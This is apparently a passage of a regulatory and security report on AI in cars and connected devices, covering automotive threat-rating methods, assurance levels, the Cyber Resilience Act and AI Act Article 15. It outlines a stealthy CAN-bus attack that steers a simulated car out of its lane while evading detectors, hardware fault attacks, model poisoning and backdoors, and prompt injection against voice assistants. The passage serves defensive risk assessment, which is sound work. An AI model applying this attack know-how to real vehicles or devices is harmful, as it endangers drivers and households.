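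It is hard to know how close real attackers are to the right-hand column. Delorme (2026), in *L'IA sait maintenant trouver les failles de votre voiture*, reports that the Japanese carmakers' association believes frontier AI has sharply increased the threat of car hacking. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) surveys infrastructure such as power grids, where attackers also have to deal with unfamiliar equipment. It concludes that AI speeds up reconnaissance and the adaptation of exploits and lowers the expertise they require, but that attackers still need access to the target and the judgement to check their results. Its strongest evidence is about AI that assists a person or works semi-autonomously. This fits the illustration fairly well, since a person there still buys the ECU, connects the electronics and visits the workshop.

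Specialists in attack ratings have only begun to address agentic AI. GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices, has an expert group on rating attacks. Slides by the group's chair, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), list agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an exploit, but propose no points for it. In the automotive method, an agent that anyone can rent would presumably count as standard equipment and add no points to the total.

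The standard already allows makers to take AI into account. Breier and Hou explain that engineers rate elapsed time against the state of expert knowledge at the time of the rating. A rating from 2023 can therefore be out of date even if the vehicle has not changed. Makers should record which attacker and tools they assumed, and look first at any attack path that is rated low because of the 17 points for a long attack.

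Engineers can also use language models to write the TARA itself. *GARAGE* (2026) describes a tool that drafts attack graphs for this purpose. The tool was least reliable where the answer depends on how a particular ECU works. It covered 15% of the techniques for running an attacker's code and 32.5% of those for controlling a compromised system remotely. *GARAGE* recommends treating the tool's output as candidate threats and leaving the feasibility ratings to experts. A carmaker that followed this advice would speed up the easier part of the analysis, but its experts would still have to spend time on the feasibility ratings, which would be changing as attackers used AI agents.

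### An attack that needs no design data

Threat analysis can also give a design too many points for secrecy. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed (2026) demonstrated this in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, using a simulation of lane keeping. In their system, a sensor measures how far the car is from the centre of the lane. A Kalman filter estimates the true position by combining each measurement with a prediction based on the car's physics, and a controller steers accordingly. Earlier designs for stealthy attacks on such systems usually assumed that the attacker knew the confidential equations for the car and the filter.

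The new attack needs only recordings of normal traffic. The attacker has already gained a position on the CAN bus between the sensor and the steering ECU, and can read messages and replace the one that reports the car's position. From the recordings, the attacker fits a formula that predicts the next position from the previous 40 samples of position, steering command and rate of turn. The attacker also measures the formula's usual error and finds the value τ that only 1% of errors exceed. During the attack, the attacker sends

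reported position = predicted position + βτ,

where β sets the strength of the attack, and increases the added term gradually from zero. Each message is plausible given the ones before it, so the filter accepts the false offset. The controller then steers the car away from its proper path to correct an error that does not exist.

With β = 8, the simulated car strayed 1.25 metres from its intended position, more than the 0.9 metres needed to leave the lane, and stayed outside the lane for 9.21 of the 9.6 seconds of the attack. Five learned intrusion detectors and two conventional monitors were running. Each detector was set to raise a false alarm on 1% of normal samples, and none raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of the samples during the attack. When cruder attacks, such as sending random or frozen values, forced the car out of its lane, the best detector raised an alarm on 66% to 100% of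 samples.

An attacker with the confidential equations achieved almost exactly the same result as the attacker with recordings. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed give the attacker with the equations 21 points, seven of them for confidential knowledge, so the feasibility is low and the risk value is 3. The attacker with recordings gets eight points, for high feasibility and a risk value of 5. A TARA limited to the better-informed attacker would have underrated the risk.

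Eight points is probably too low for a complete attack on a real car. It includes the time to record traffic and fit the formula, but not the time to break through a gateway or tap the wiring. The simulation also covered only three runs of a single lane change, with a 380 kg vehicle at 20 km/h. These limits affect the size of the result more than the argument about knowledge, because anyone who can record traffic on the bus can learn much of what the design documents contain.

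### What the points leave out

The five factors also take no account of whether anyone would notice the attack. In Mairaj ud din and Ahmed's analysis, the stealthy attack has the same risk value as sending random numbers, although detectors catch the random numbers almost every time. They propose multiplying impact and feasibility by the share of the attack that the best detector misses:

risk = 1 + impact × feasibility × (1 − highest alarm rate).

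On this scale, the stealthy attack scores 4.91 and the random values score 1.01. The formula treats an alarm as if it stopped the attack, which is questionable. When the simulated attacker blocked the position message, a monitor detected it immediately and the risk value fell to 1.00, but the car still strayed 1.02 metres and left its lane for about a second. The alarm rates also come from attacks the researchers tried, and an attacker can design new ones. Reporting the detection rate next to the risk value would be safer than combining them.

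Attacks on built-in language models often depend on something the victim does. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) adapts the TARA to assistants based on language models and replaces the five factors with the average of six scores, one of which rates the user's involvement. An attack that needs no action from the user gets the highest score, and one triggered by a common request, such as asking for recent emails, scores slightly lower. For a car's voice assistant, this score seems more informative than the equipment factor, since the attacker may need only an email account.

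The method also works less well for attacks on the perception model itself. Breier and Hou note that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility. They also cite Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models for automated driving and concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort. The TARA can still include such attacks, because a road sign that the model misreads fits the definition of a threat scenario well enough. However, the points it produces for them are less reliable than those for a Bluetooth break-in.

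### Hardware attacks and missing evidence

In the illustration, the attacker must get past a memory lock and a software check, both typical targets for hardware attacks. Breier and Hou's guide covers three kinds. In side-channel analysis, the attacker infers secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. In fault injection, a brief disturbance, such as a dip in the supply voltage, makes the chip skip a check. Equipment for voltage faults starts at tens of dollars. In the third kind, the attacker gets in through a debugging port that the maker left open.

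Breier and Hou show that the standard's example methods handle these attacks badly. The distance-based and CVSS methods always rate the feasibility of these attacks as very low because they require physical access. The points method can give the same attack any of the four ratings. For an electromagnetic fault that defeats a software check, the first attacker to work out the method gets 27 points (very low feasibility), assuming unlimited access to the unit. With the same access, someone who follows the published instructions gets 11 (high). The total is 15 (medium) if that follower has only workshop access, and 21 (low) for a thief who has to remove and reinstall the unit secretly.

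An AI agent spares an attacker months of preliminary work, much as published instructions do. Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks from the start for the follower, who repeats an attack that others have worked out, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade and attack methods spread in that time. A carmaker that did so would be less surprised by AI-assisted attackers, but would also pay for more protection and testing than some of its cars turn out to need.

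They also propose a rule for when a maker has to prove that a component resists a hardware attack. An argument is enough if no plausible attacker can carry out the attack, or if the impact is small. If the impact is severe but limited to one vehicle, the maker needs a documented evaluation, for instance from the chip supplier. The maker needs test results if the impact is major or severe and the attack either works across many vehicles or defeats a basic safeguard, such as the check on software updates. Until the evidence exists, the maker cannot count the component as resistant. Under this rule, the altered perception model would require a test, since the attacker defeats the update check and the impact is severe.

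Breier and Hou tried the rule on a hypothetical gateway. The two simpler methods gave all seven physical attack paths risk values of 1 or 2, even though one path was an open debugging port that exposed a secret shared by every car of the type. Their rule raised that path's value to 4. They also examined ten published attacks on car components, seven of which went through a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update function. This suggests makers should check those functions before paying for an expensive cryptographic evaluation. But all ten attacks had succeeded, so the sample cannot show how often the rule would require unnecessary tests.

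The guide has no separate treatment of AI accelerators, the chips or parts of chips that run neural networks. It mentions that side channels and faults can reveal a model's parameters, and it lists proprietary models among the assets whose confidentiality has financial value. It does not work through an attack on a model's integrity like the one illustrated above, or say which tests an accelerator should pass. Its general rule still applies to models. In one of its examples, researchers found that a countermeasure that shuffles the order of a chip's operations leaked information through the shuffling itself, and a later version designed for neural networks had to fix the leak. A supplier's statement that its accelerator has such a countermeasure is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

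### How thoroughly engineers must check

The risk value helps a maker decide which attacks to defend against. A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the defence. ISO/SAE 21434 introduced the idea in an annex with four levels. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a publicly available specification (a temporary kind of standard), is meant to make the idea usable for companies. Its draft has three levels, basic, intermediate and advanced, according to *Overview of PAS 8475*, a presentation by project co-chair Lightman (2025).

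Engineers assign a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) to each cybersecurity goal based on the impact of the attack it is meant to prevent and the attack vector (whether the attacker comes through a network or needs physical access). The requirements derived from a goal inherit its level. Wooderson (2025) explains in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* that engineers then develop each electronic control unit (ECU) to the highest level among its requirements. If a gateway has ten basic requirements and one advanced one, they develop the whole gateway to the advanced level.

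A higher CAL calls for broader or deeper checks. Engineers might broaden them by adding fuzzing, penetration testing and source code analysis to ordinary requirements tests. They might deepen them by deriving test cases from the limits of each input and from their experience of past errors, as well as from the written requirements. The level can also determine who judges the result. In one proposal that Wooderson describes, the basic level needs no cybersecurity assessment, the intermediate level needs an assessor with a different direct superior from the developers, and the advanced level needs one whose management, budget and authority are independent of the developers' department.

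Lightman notes that a CAL should rest on stable factors, because risk can change over time. This makes sense for a development project, which can hardly change its whole test plan whenever someone publishes an attack. But it also means that better attack tools do not raise the level. In the illustration, the AI agent raises the risk value from 2 to 5 while impact and vector stay the same, so the CAL does not change. In the standard's original four-level example, severe impact combined with physical access gives only CAL2. (Another threat to the same ECU, such as a forged update sent over a network, could still require more.)

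The published examples of breadth and depth also suit conventional software better than learned models. They include checks on the flow of data through a program and tests at the limits of its inputs, but no tests with adversarial examples and no review of training data. A team could follow these examples to develop a perception model to a high CAL without ever testing whether adversarial inputs can fool it.

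PAS 8475 also introduces targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the feasibility rating that an attack should have once the defences are in place. Lightman gives the example of a carmaker that buys a component to sit behind its secure gateway. The carmaker tells the supplier to reduce the feasibility of attacks on the component's communication path to medium, without having to reveal the rest of its design. Unlike a CAL, this target changes meaning as attackers improve. A component that would have met the target against a human expert may, without any change to its design, miss it against a proficient attacker with an AI agent. Contracts that use such a target should therefore state which attacker the rating assumes and when the supplier must repeat it.

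### Open problems and the next edition

The people developing the CAL have not settled how precise it can be, because ISO/SAE 21434 covers the whole supply chain and mathematical proofs that suit a chip are no use for a complete vehicle. Wooderson suggests separate profiles for vehicles, ECUs, software and chips, each with its own examples of breadth and depth. The developers also have not decided whether to link the CAL to outside evaluations such as SESIP, which laboratories use to assess secure microcontrollers. Results from accredited laboratories would be easier to compare, but the industry commonly complains that such evaluations are slow, expensive and a threat to trade secrets. Without separate profiles or outside evaluations, two suppliers could claim the same CAL for very different amounts of work.

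ISO/SAE PAS 8475 is late. Krzeszewski (2024), a co-convener of the working group, expected publication in July 2025. By December 2025, Wooderson (*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, 2025) expected it in the first quarter of 2026, with TAF in an annex that imposes no requirements. The German standards body's catalogue lists a draft dated July 2026 (DIN, *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026), and Breier and Hou still described the document as "under publication" in October.

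Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the second edition to begin in 2026 and take at least three years, so publication before 2029 is unlikely. The working group plans to keep the standard's scope and structure, incorporate its separate guidance on verification and validation, and add at least two TARA examples so that companies do not treat a single one as a blueprint. It also plans to explain how a supplier can carry out a TARA with only partial information about the vehicle. The main changes Krzeszewski lists do not mention AI, whether in the vehicle or used by attackers. The attack-potential values could change sooner in their source, ISO/IEC 18045, which reached its fourth edition in May (ISO/IEC, 2026). However, carmakers that use the example values in ISO/SAE 21434 are still working with those from 2021.

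## Which security rules apply to other connected products?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to almost anything that contains software and can exchange data, including home cameras, voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners. These three products do not need an authority's permission before they go on sale in the European Union. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to show that their products meet the Act, but for most products they will do the assessment themselves. The Act's security requirements treat machine-learning models like other software, although one article links the Act to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

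### What counts as a product

The Act covers any "product with digital elements", which means hardware or software together with its remote data processing. Components sold separately also count. The product's intended or foreseeable use must include a data connection to a device or network, either directly or as part of a larger system.

Remote data processing is software that runs outside the product, that the maker designed or had designed, and that the product needs for at least one of its functions. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of storing and retrieving a connected camera's recordings. The maker's internal systems do not count. These include the automated pipelines that developers use to build and release software, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the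 Commission's guidance.

If a maker runs its own language model to answer questions from users of its voice assistant, it has to secure that model as part of the product. If the assistant sends the questions to another company's general-purpose model, that model seems to fall outside the product, because the Act excludes cloud services designed outside the maker's responsibility. The maker would still have to consider the risk of using that model in its own assessment. The servers used to train the maker's models are probably outside the product too, by analogy with the build pipelines. An attacker could plant a backdoor there, so the maker's general duty to develop the product securely would have to cover that risk.

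### Chargers, apps and accessories

The Act exempts products covered by Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the EU law on type approval for cars, vans, lorries, buses and their components. That law already applies UN Regulation No. 155, so a carmaker does not have to demonstrate a vehicle's cybersecurity under both laws.

The exemption does not cover everything that connects to a car. The Act should apply to a networked home charger, a dashcam, or a dongle that plugs into the diagnostic port and reports the owner's driving to an insurer, because none of these needs vehicle type approval. The Act doesn't name them, but they fit its general definition. A phone app that unlocks the car is probably covered too, since Orrick explains that the Act applies to software the user downloads or installs, but usually not to software the user only accesses remotely. The carmaker must also consider such an app in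 its risk assessment under No. 155.

It is less clear whether the Act covers parts. A camera unit approved as part of a car appears to be exempt, but a general-purpose microcontroller sold to both carmakers and appliance makers appears to be covered. The Act also exempts spare parts identical to those they replace. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an analysis of the Commission's draft guidance, lists components meant for exempt products among the topics that needed explanation.

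This boundary matters because an attacker who takes over the dongle may be able to read and send messages on the car's internal network, which is much of the access that the simulated lane-keeping attack by Mairaj ud din and Ahmed required. A type-approval authority assesses the car, but under the Act the dongle's maker can assess the dongle without a third party.

### The essential requirements

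Annex I of the Act begins with a general duty to provide "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Thirteen more specific requirements follow, and each applies where the maker's risk assessment shows it is relevant. A camera, for example, must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must accept security updates, keep out unauthorised users, protect its recordings, collect no more data than it needs and let its owner erase everything. The maker must also test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities and keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the software components in the product.

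Carmakers can decide in their threat analysis to retain a risk and record the reasons. According to Orrick's account of the guidance, makers of other connected products have less freedom and cannot judge a risk by their own tolerance for it, their commercial strategy or the cost of reducing it. If the available measures cannot adequately address the risk, they may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

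The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could cause problems for AI products. Under the Act, a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Suppose researchers publish a clothing pattern that hides its wearer from a camera's person detector. If the pattern works only when someone edits the image file, the maker can reasonably argue that the vulnerability isn't exploitable. If it works when someone wears it on a porch at night, the vulnerability seems to meet the definition. The requirements apply to each unit when the maker places it on the market, so the maker would have to address the vulnerability before supplying more cameras of the same model. The Act doesn't specify how much resistance to such patterns would be enough.

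Other requirements only partly fit learned components. The maker must protect programs, commands and data against unauthorised changes, which covers an attacker who swaps the model file but not one who wears a pattern designed to fool the model. The software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of the product's software, and the Act defines software as computer code. A maker could argue that a model's weights are not code and leave the model off the list, along with any record of who trained it.

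### Classes of product

The Act lists some products as important, in two classes, and a few as critical. All other products are in what is usually called the default class. A product's class determines which conformity assessment procedures the maker can use to show that it meets the requirements.

| Class | Examples | How the maker can show conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Robot vacuum cleaner, home charger | Any procedure, including self-assessment |
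| Important, class I | Home virtual assistants, security cameras, smart door locks, toys that speak or film | Self-assessment where the maker fully applies a recognised standard, specification or certification scheme; otherwise type examination or full quality assurance |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant microcontrollers | Type examination, full quality assurance or certification |
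| Critical | Smartcards, secure elements, smart meter gateways | Certification if the Commission requires it; otherwise as for class II |

Many consumer products with AI are in class I for reasons unrelated to their AI. The Act's criteria for the important classes are how much the security of other systems depends on a product, and how much it could harm other products or its users. A baby monitor, for example, is in class I whether or not it has a model that recognises crying.

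A product's class depends on its core functionality. Orrick reports that the guidance defines this as the main features or capabilities the product needs for its intended purpose, judged partly from its advertising and technical documentation. A fridge with a built-in voice assistant is therefore still treated as a fridge and stays in the default class. Including a tamper-resistant chip in a camera does not move the camera to class II. A home robot that uses its camera only to avoid furniture would probably be in the default class, but the same robot advertised as a night guard might well be in class I.

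### One camera, four routes

An indoor security camera with an on-device person detector and a cloud service that stores clips, for example, belongs to class I. The maker must prepare technical documentation for every route, including the risk assessment, a description of the design and test reports.

In self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, the maker checks the camera against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. No outsider has to see the file before the camera is sold, but market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market, can demand it later. For a class I camera, this route depends on harmonised standards, which give a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has cited them, but only for the requirements they cover. The maker must have a notified body, an independent organisation designated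 by a national authority, assess any other requirements.

The guidance makes self-assessment easier when the harmonised standard covers only a product's core functionality. Orrick explains that the maker can still assess the whole product itself, provided that it applies the standard to the core and takes additional measures against the risks from other functions. A maker that treats person detection as an extra could therefore assess the detector without a standard for it. A maker that sells the camera as an intruder detector could hardly call detection an extra, but it too could self-assess without testing the camera on adversarial examples if the camera standard covered the relevant requirements and included no such test.

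In type examination, a notified body examines the documentation and specimens of at least the critical parts. It carries out or commissions the tests it considers appropriate, and issues a certificate if the camera passes. The maker declares that every unit it produces matches the approved type. The maker must also inform the body of any change that may affect conformity, and such a change needs additional approval. Retraining the detector could be such a change, but the maker has to recognise it as one. The body must follow the state of the art and consider whether new developments mean the approved type may no longer comply, so a newly published attack on person detectors could lead it to investigate.

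Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves the maker's system for designing, testing and maintaining its products, much as an authority audits a carmaker's CSMS. The auditors visit the company and review the documentation for one product model in each category. At least one auditor must have experience in the product field and technology. The maker must report changes to its quality system but not to each product, which suits a company that retrains its detector every month.

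The maker could also use a European cybersecurity certificate, if the Commission has recognised the certification scheme for this purpose. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the last quarter of 2026 as the due date for a legal act linking the EU's Common Criteria scheme to the Cyber Resilience Act. Laboratories have used Common Criteria mostly for chips, smartcards and network equipment, so few camera makers are likely to use it for a whole camera.

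A shopper can learn little from the box about how a product was assessed. The notified body's number appears beside the CE marking only if the product went through full quality assurance. A camera that a laboratory has examined carries the same marking as one its maker assessed alone, and only the full declaration of conformity shows the difference.

### Standards and guidance in late 2026

The standards on which class I self-assessment depends are not ready. In 2025 the EU's three standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, accepted a request for around 41 of them, according to the independent guide *Where the CRA stands today* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026). Fifteen are general and the rest cover particular kinds of product. The Commission announced the publication of the first two in November 2026: EN 40000-1-1, on vocabulary, and EN 40000-1-2, on principles and risk management. These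 set out a common framework, and the product standards will contain the detailed requirements.

The companion standard on vulnerability handling was still a draft in November. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported that ETSI had put 17 product standards up for approval in August. The comment periods ran until mid-November at the latest. A general standard on the security properties of products is due on 30 October 2027, according to the CRA Guide, an online handbook. That is six weeks before makers must comply. A finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it, and cyberresilienceact.eu reported in November that the Journal had not yet cited any for this Act.

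If the camera standard is late, every maker of a class I camera will need a notified body. The Act asks member states to try to have enough of these bodies by 11 December 2026, but they could only begin notifying them under the Act in June. Under certain conditions, the Commission can write common specifications to replace missing standards. A small company planning to launch an AI camera in early 2028 would be wise to contact a notified body well before then.

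The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes it as a non-binding document with 67 practical examples. The law firm Jones Day (2026) nevertheless expects authorities and notified bodies to consult it so that they interpret the rules consistently. The guidance clarifies which products the Act covers and when a software update counts as a substantial modification, which can require a new assessment. It leaves the overlap with the AI Act to possible later guidance, so makers of AI cameras still have to work out for themselves part of how the two laws apply to them.

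### Baseline standards, national law and labels

ETSI EN 303 645, first published as a European standard in 2020, is a widely used security baseline for makers of consumer devices. Its provisions fall into 13 groups, the first of which bans universal default passwords. Others require secure updates, protected communication, a way to report vulnerabilities and as few exposed interfaces as possible.

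A companion specification, ETSI TS 103 701, explains how to test against the baseline. The maker states which provisions the device meets and describes how each mechanism works. The tester first checks on paper whether the described design would satisfy the provision, and then checks whether the device behaves as described. For passwords, the tester examines how the factory generates them and then looks for obvious patterns in the passwords of real devices. This method works well because the password provision is fairly clear. EN 303 645 also requires devices to validate input, but only input that arrives through user interfaces, programming interfaces or networks, so the requirement does not cover the images a camera captures.

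The EU has had binding security rules for wireless devices since August 2025, under the Radio Equipment Directive. The rules aim to protect networks, protect personal data and guard against fraud, and the standard EN 18031 has one part for each aim. Assessors use the standard's decision trees to determine whether a device needs a given mechanism, such as access control, and then whether that mechanism is adequate. The Official Journal has cited EN 18031 with restrictions. For example, if a device lets the user choose not to set a password, the standard gives no presumption of conformity on that point, and the maker needs a notified body.

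A Wi-Fi camera on sale in 2026 must meet the security rules for radio equipment. The Cyber Resilience Act includes all the elements of those rules. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, reported a draft repeal that would end the radio rules on the day the Act applies in full.

The United Kingdom requires much less. Under its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, in force for consumer products since April 2024, manufacturers must avoid universal default passwords, explain how to report a security problem and state how long they will provide security updates. They must sign a statement of compliance, but they do not need laboratory testing. Smart car chargers are exempt because they have their own regulations. A camera could meet all three requirements and still have serious flaws in its cloud service, but banning universal default passwords removes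 one of the easiest ways to break into a device.

The United States chose a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, for wireless consumer products. Under the plan that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 2024, accredited laboratories would test products against criteria based on NIST's work, and a code on the label would direct buyers to security information. The programme stalled before products could carry the mark. The FCC investigated the Chinese connections of UL Solutions, the testing company it had chosen as lead administrator, and UL withdrew in December 2025, leaving no lead administrator to coordinate the scheme.

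Singapore uses a security label with four levels. Makers declare that their products meet the lower two levels, while laboratories analyse the software for the third and try to break into the device for the fourth. Unlike the CE marking, this label shows buyers how much outside testing a product has had.

### Certified chips in uncertified products

Independent laboratories evaluate chips most thoroughly. Under Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, the maker writes a security target, which states what the product protects, against whom and under which assumptions. A laboratory checks the design and development evidence, searches for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them, and a certification body reviews the result. The laboratory rates attacks by the effort they require, using ISO/IEC 18045, which is also where the points in the automotive threat analysis come from. Evaluation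 assurance levels from 1 to 7 describe how thorough the evaluation was. The laboratory evaluates only what the security target claims, so a product with a high level may have few security functions.

Common Criteria evaluations are often too slow and expensive for cheap connected devices. GlobalPlatform developed a simplified method based on them, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP), which has since become the European standard EN 17927. It is meant for the platforms on which devices are built, such as a microcontroller with its basic software. SESIP has five levels. The first relies on the developer's self-assessment. At the second, a laboratory attacks the platform without access to its source code, and at the third the laboratory can use the source code. The fourth and fifth require resistance to stronger attackers, and the fifth is designed to reuse Common Criteria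 evaluations.

Hundreds of products can rely on a single evaluation of a chip. Suppose the camera stores its keys in a certified secure element, a small chip built to resist physical attack. The camera's maker can cite the certificate as evidence that the keys are hard to extract. A laboratory that examines the camera then doesn't need to repeat months of work on the chip, but it does have to check that the camera uses the certified version and follows the chip's security instructions. The certificate is of little use if the developers leave a debugging mode open or copy the keys into ordinary memory.

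The Cyber Resilience Act supports this reuse, but a recognised certificate gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. The camera's maker must also exercise due diligence on the components it buys, for example by checking for a CE marking, known vulnerabilities and a history of regular updates.

A certified chip can check the person detector's digital signature before the camera loads the model, which makes it much harder to install an altered one. The chip cannot detect a backdoor that was in the model when the maker signed it, or help the detector recognise someone wearing a printed pattern. If a maker advertises "certified security" because of the chip, the claim applies to only a small part of the camera.

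### Self-assessment or outside testing

The main argument for self-assessment is the number of products. The Commission has estimated that about nine in ten products under the Act will be in the default class. Laboratories could not examine them all, and the fees would burden small companies most. Makers also know their products better than an outsider who sees them for a few weeks. Outside testing can also delay improvements. For example, a company waiting for approval of a retrained detector may keep selling the weaker one.

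The argument against it is that makers have a reason to test less thoroughly. Buyers cannot see whether a camera is secure, so thorough tests raise its cost but may not raise its sales. A maker that finds a serious flaw just before launch may be tempted to rate it as minor. Outside assessors have conflicts of interest too, because the maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees. The Act reduces these conflicts. It forbids the maker to apply to several bodies for the same examination and requires that assessors' pay not depend on their results.

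For the conventional parts of a default-class product, self-assessment seems acceptable if authorities regularly buy products and test them. Specifications such as TS 103 701 set out the checks for makers, and an authority can repeat them to expose a false declaration. The case for outside testing is stronger for cameras, locks and voice assistants, where a failure can expose a family's private life or let in a burglar. Yet once the standards arrive, the Act will let makers of class I products avoid outside testing by following them.

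Sending every AI camera to a notified body would not ensure that its detector is tested properly. The Act requires the body's staff to know the product field and the legal requirements, but it does not specify a test for learned components. Two bodies could examine the same detector, one using a few printed patterns and the other using none, and both could issue a certificate. The product standards would need to state which attacks to try, under what lighting and at what distances, and what failure rate is acceptable. Without this, a notified body can competently check the camera's updates and encryption but will depend largely on the maker's own results for the detector.

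## What do AI laws and AI standards add?

Unlike UN Regulation No. 155 and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's AI Act specifically mentions attacks on learned models. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand poisoned training data and adversarial examples, among other attacks. But the article does not apply directly to cars, and most home products fall outside the high-risk category. The European standard meant to explain how to test for these attacks was still a draft in mid-2026.

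### The attacks in Article 15

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk AI system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout its life. The maker must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means resilience to attempts by unauthorised third parties to change the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

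Article 15 lists five AI-specific problems: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained parts that the maker builds on), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Where appropriate, makers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. For example, the maker of a lift that reopens its doors when a camera model detects a person might deal with poisoning by checking where the training images came from, searching them for suspicious labels, and keeping an older model to fall back on. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, although an authority could plausibly treat it as an input designed to cause a mistake.

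The article does not specify how much protection is "appropriate". It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. That requirement does not mention cybersecurity, though the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics" might include it.

The difference between robustness and cybersecurity is whether someone caused the problem deliberately. It is a robustness problem if the lift's model misses a person in poor light, and a cybersecurity problem if it misses a person wearing a printed pattern designed to fool it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) relates the legal terms to a similar distinction in machine learning, between non-adversarial and adversarial robustness. It concludes that both requirements demand resilience against disruptions to performance, and it finds shortcomings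 in how the Act expresses them. The maker has to show compliance with both.

### Most home products are not high-risk

An AI system in a product is high-risk mainly if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and a law listed in the Act's Annex I requires an outside body to assess that product. Annex III lists other high-risk uses of AI, including some kinds of biometrics.

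Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, AI that serves only convenience or user assistance is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A voice assistant that plays music and answers questions is therefore not a safety component.

It is harder to tell whether an intruder detector in a home camera is high-risk. It might count as a safety component, because the definition includes protecting property. The camera also falls under the EU's radio equipment law, which is in Annex I and sometimes requires assessment by a notified body. But under the Omnibus, an outside assessment does not make a product high-risk if it is required only because of risks unrelated to health and safety. Article 15 therefore does not seem to apply to the camera, and its maker has to meet only the general requirements of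 the Cyber Resilience Act.

### One assessment for two laws

Some products are subject to both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. An example is a baby monitor that uses a child's face to judge the child's mood. The monitor is high-risk under the AI Act because emotion recognition is an Annex III use, and the Cyber Resilience Act lists baby monitors as important products.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker does not have to demonstrate cybersecurity twice. The monitor counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the maker's processes meet that Act's requirements for handling vulnerabilities, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The maker can also include the cybersecurity risk assessment in the risk assessment that the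 AI Act requires. The Omnibus added a matching provision to the AI Act.

The condition on the declaration matters most for AI. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirements do not mention poisoning or adversarial examples, so a maker could meet them with good passwords, encryption and updates. But without evidence on the attacks listed in Article 15 of the AI Act, the maker could not truthfully declare the level of protection that article requires. It is still unclear how much evidence is enough.

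Article 12 does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the baby monitor's maker has to show separately that the model works in dim light and with a slightly dirty lens. Testers could run these tests together with the adversarial ones, using the same images.

In principle, the AI Act's assessment procedure applies to the whole product. But if the AI Act would let the maker assess the product itself and the Cyber Resilience Act would require a notified body, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure applies to the cybersecurity requirements. Adding emotion recognition to a baby monitor therefore does not remove any requirement for a notified body to assess its cybersecurity.

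### Cars, machinery and the new dates

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Article 15 applies directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A, such as lifts and toys. Section B lists laws with their own approval systems, including those for cars and aircraft. For high-risk AI in these products, little of the AI Act applies beyond its classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and its amendments to other laws. A carmaker therefore does not have to show an approval authority that its pedestrian detector meets Article 15.

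Article 15 of the AI Act can still affect cars through vehicle law. The Act amended the EU's main type-approval laws to require the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain further rules on AI safety components. These amendments have applied since 27 July 2026. They set no deadline for new vehicle rules, and they do not bind the UN groups that write Regulation No. 155 and the rules on automated driving. The wording "take into account" also leaves the Commission considerable freedom. It could use Article 15 to require a test of perception models under attack, or decide that the existing audit is enough.

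The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but with firmer obligations. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a maker of warehouse robots can rely on the standards written for the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the European Parliament had wanted to move every product law from Section A to Section B. That would have left Article 15 with no direct effect on AI that is high-risk because of the product it is built into.

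| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Act's amendments to vehicle and other Section B laws |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for Annex III uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act in full |
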